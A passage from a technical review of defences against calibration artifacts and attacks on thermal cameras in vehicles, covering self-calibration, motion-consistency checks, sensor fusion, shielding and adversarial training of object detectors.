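*RASC* (region-aware self-calibration) shows how much an array can correct itself if it has a few reliable readings. Its main experiment uses a 16 by 16 grid of contact temperature sensors on a circuit board, not a camera. After soldering and installation, the sensors' average readings differed by up to 0.57 °C, about five times what the factory specification allows.

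The software divides the array into small overlapping groups whose sensors should all be at nearly the same temperature. In each group, it discards the most extreme readings, averages the rest, and adjusts every sensor's gain and offset to fit that average. It then reconciles the results of overlapping groups. About 5 percent of the sensors (12 of 256) serve as trusted references and keep their factory values. On the real array, this reduced the remaining fixed pattern by 71 percent, from 0.052 to 0.015 °C. In a harder test, the method removed 91 percent of the artificial errors added to the array, which were roughly ten times as large as the real drift.

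In theory, the group average stays reliable even if a fifth of the sensors in a group give arbitrarily wrong readings. This helps against scattered faults, but a calibration artifact is one connected shape. In the middle of a false pedestrian 40 pixels wide, every pixel in a small group would have the same error, so the group average would have it too. Only comparison with the trusted references would reveal the error, and a microbolometer array has no obvious equivalent to those references because all of its pixels drift.

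The method also assumes that temperature changes smoothly from one sensor to the next. According to the paper, this assumption fails near sharp thermal edges, which are common in street scenes. The result therefore supports the value of an independent reference more strongly than it supports using this method in a vehicle.

### Checking how a detected object moves

Software could recognise a calibration artifact without access to the offset map, because the artifact keeps its position and size in the image while the vehicle moves. For example, a real person standing 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h might be 118 pixels tall in the image. Half a second later, when the car has covered 5.6 metres, the person would be 145 pixels tall, while an artifact that also started at 118 pixels would be the same height as before.

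The check has to include size as well as position. A pedestrian about to be hit by a car moving at constant speed also stays at nearly the same place in the image, but appears larger as the car approaches. Software that rejected every shape with a fixed position would therefore ignore the people in most danger. Waiting for enough frames also leaves less distance for braking, and the check doesn't work while the vehicle is stationary.

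Stone and colleagues' drone makes a similar check on single points in the thermal image, such as the corners of objects. The software normally waits until it has at least ten valid observations of a point, which takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second. It then calculates where the point would have to be in space and discards observations that don't fit. Near the centre of the image, it also compares the calculated distance with the laser range finder's reading. This runs in real time on a small onboard computer, so computing power need not be a barrier. However, the method is meant to remove bad measurements from navigation, and nobody has tested it on a false pedestrian. While the drone hovers, the software may also accept unverified points if it has nothing better, which would be risky in a system for detecting obstacles.

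Requiring a detection to repeat across frames would not protect against a calibration artifact. The artifact looks nearly the same in every frame, so repetition would make the false detection seem more reliable. The requirement does give some protection against attacks that work only from certain angles. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic-sign recognition, cites earlier evidence that evading detection in single frames is not enough to defeat a real system.

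### Comparing the camera with other sensors

A false pedestrian in the offset map is not present in the scene, so an independent sensor should not detect it. Combining the images inside one model does not make full use of this, since some fusion models still reported the false pedestrian. Running detection separately on each sensor's images and comparing the results would at least make the disagreement available to the software that controls the brakes.

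A visible-light camera is least helpful at night, when the thermal camera matters most. Aaryan and Zhou point out that a missing detection in the visible image then is not evidence of an attack on its own. They recommend weighting each sensor by its reliability under current conditions and combining this with checks over time. They did not test these proposals on a vehicle. They also expect real heat sources with a plausible human shape to pass such checks.

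Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark. If the thermal camera detected a false pedestrian, lidar would measure the distance to whatever was behind the pedestrian's apparent position. Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that fog and rain scatter the laser light and reduce its range. Weather affects radar less, but radar's resolution may be too low to distinguish a person from other objects. A system that ignored every pedestrian detected only by the thermal camera would therefore lose much of the camera's benefit.

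Disagreement between sensors could instead trigger a new flat-field correction. If the pixels have recovered from the heat, the correction removes an artifact but leaves a real person in view. The vehicle would need a rule for how to act while the correction interrupts the thermal image. No published test of this combination appears to exist.

### Shielding and training

Shielding with a metal housing and good grounding reduces the electromagnetic interference that reaches the circuits, but it has no effect on heat that arrives through the lens. Jiang and colleagues warn in their review that security researchers tend to overestimate the protection from ordinary compatibility rules. Most devices must pass tests for accidental interference, yet many remain vulnerable to signals designed to disturb them.

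Training the object detector on images with fixed-pattern errors would require no change to the camera. The nearest evidence is mixed and comes from attacks that alter the scene. Hu and colleagues found that training on attacked images worked better against their universal cold pattern than repairing the image. The attack still had a success rate of 66.09 percent after a repair method filled in the suspicious areas. In the study of near-infrared attacks, training on attacked images reduced the success rate only to 62.89 percent, about the same as smoothing the image.

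Those attacks make a model miss or mislabel something that is there. A false pedestrian is a different problem, because the model would have to learn that some human outlines are not people. Darkness alone can't reliably separate the two, since a real person can look darker than a sunlit road. Removing the error before detection would be safer, but a smooth correction like UniCD's would not remove the shape. A model that receives several frames at once could learn the difference in motion if its training videos include artifacts that stay fixed in the image while the camera moves.
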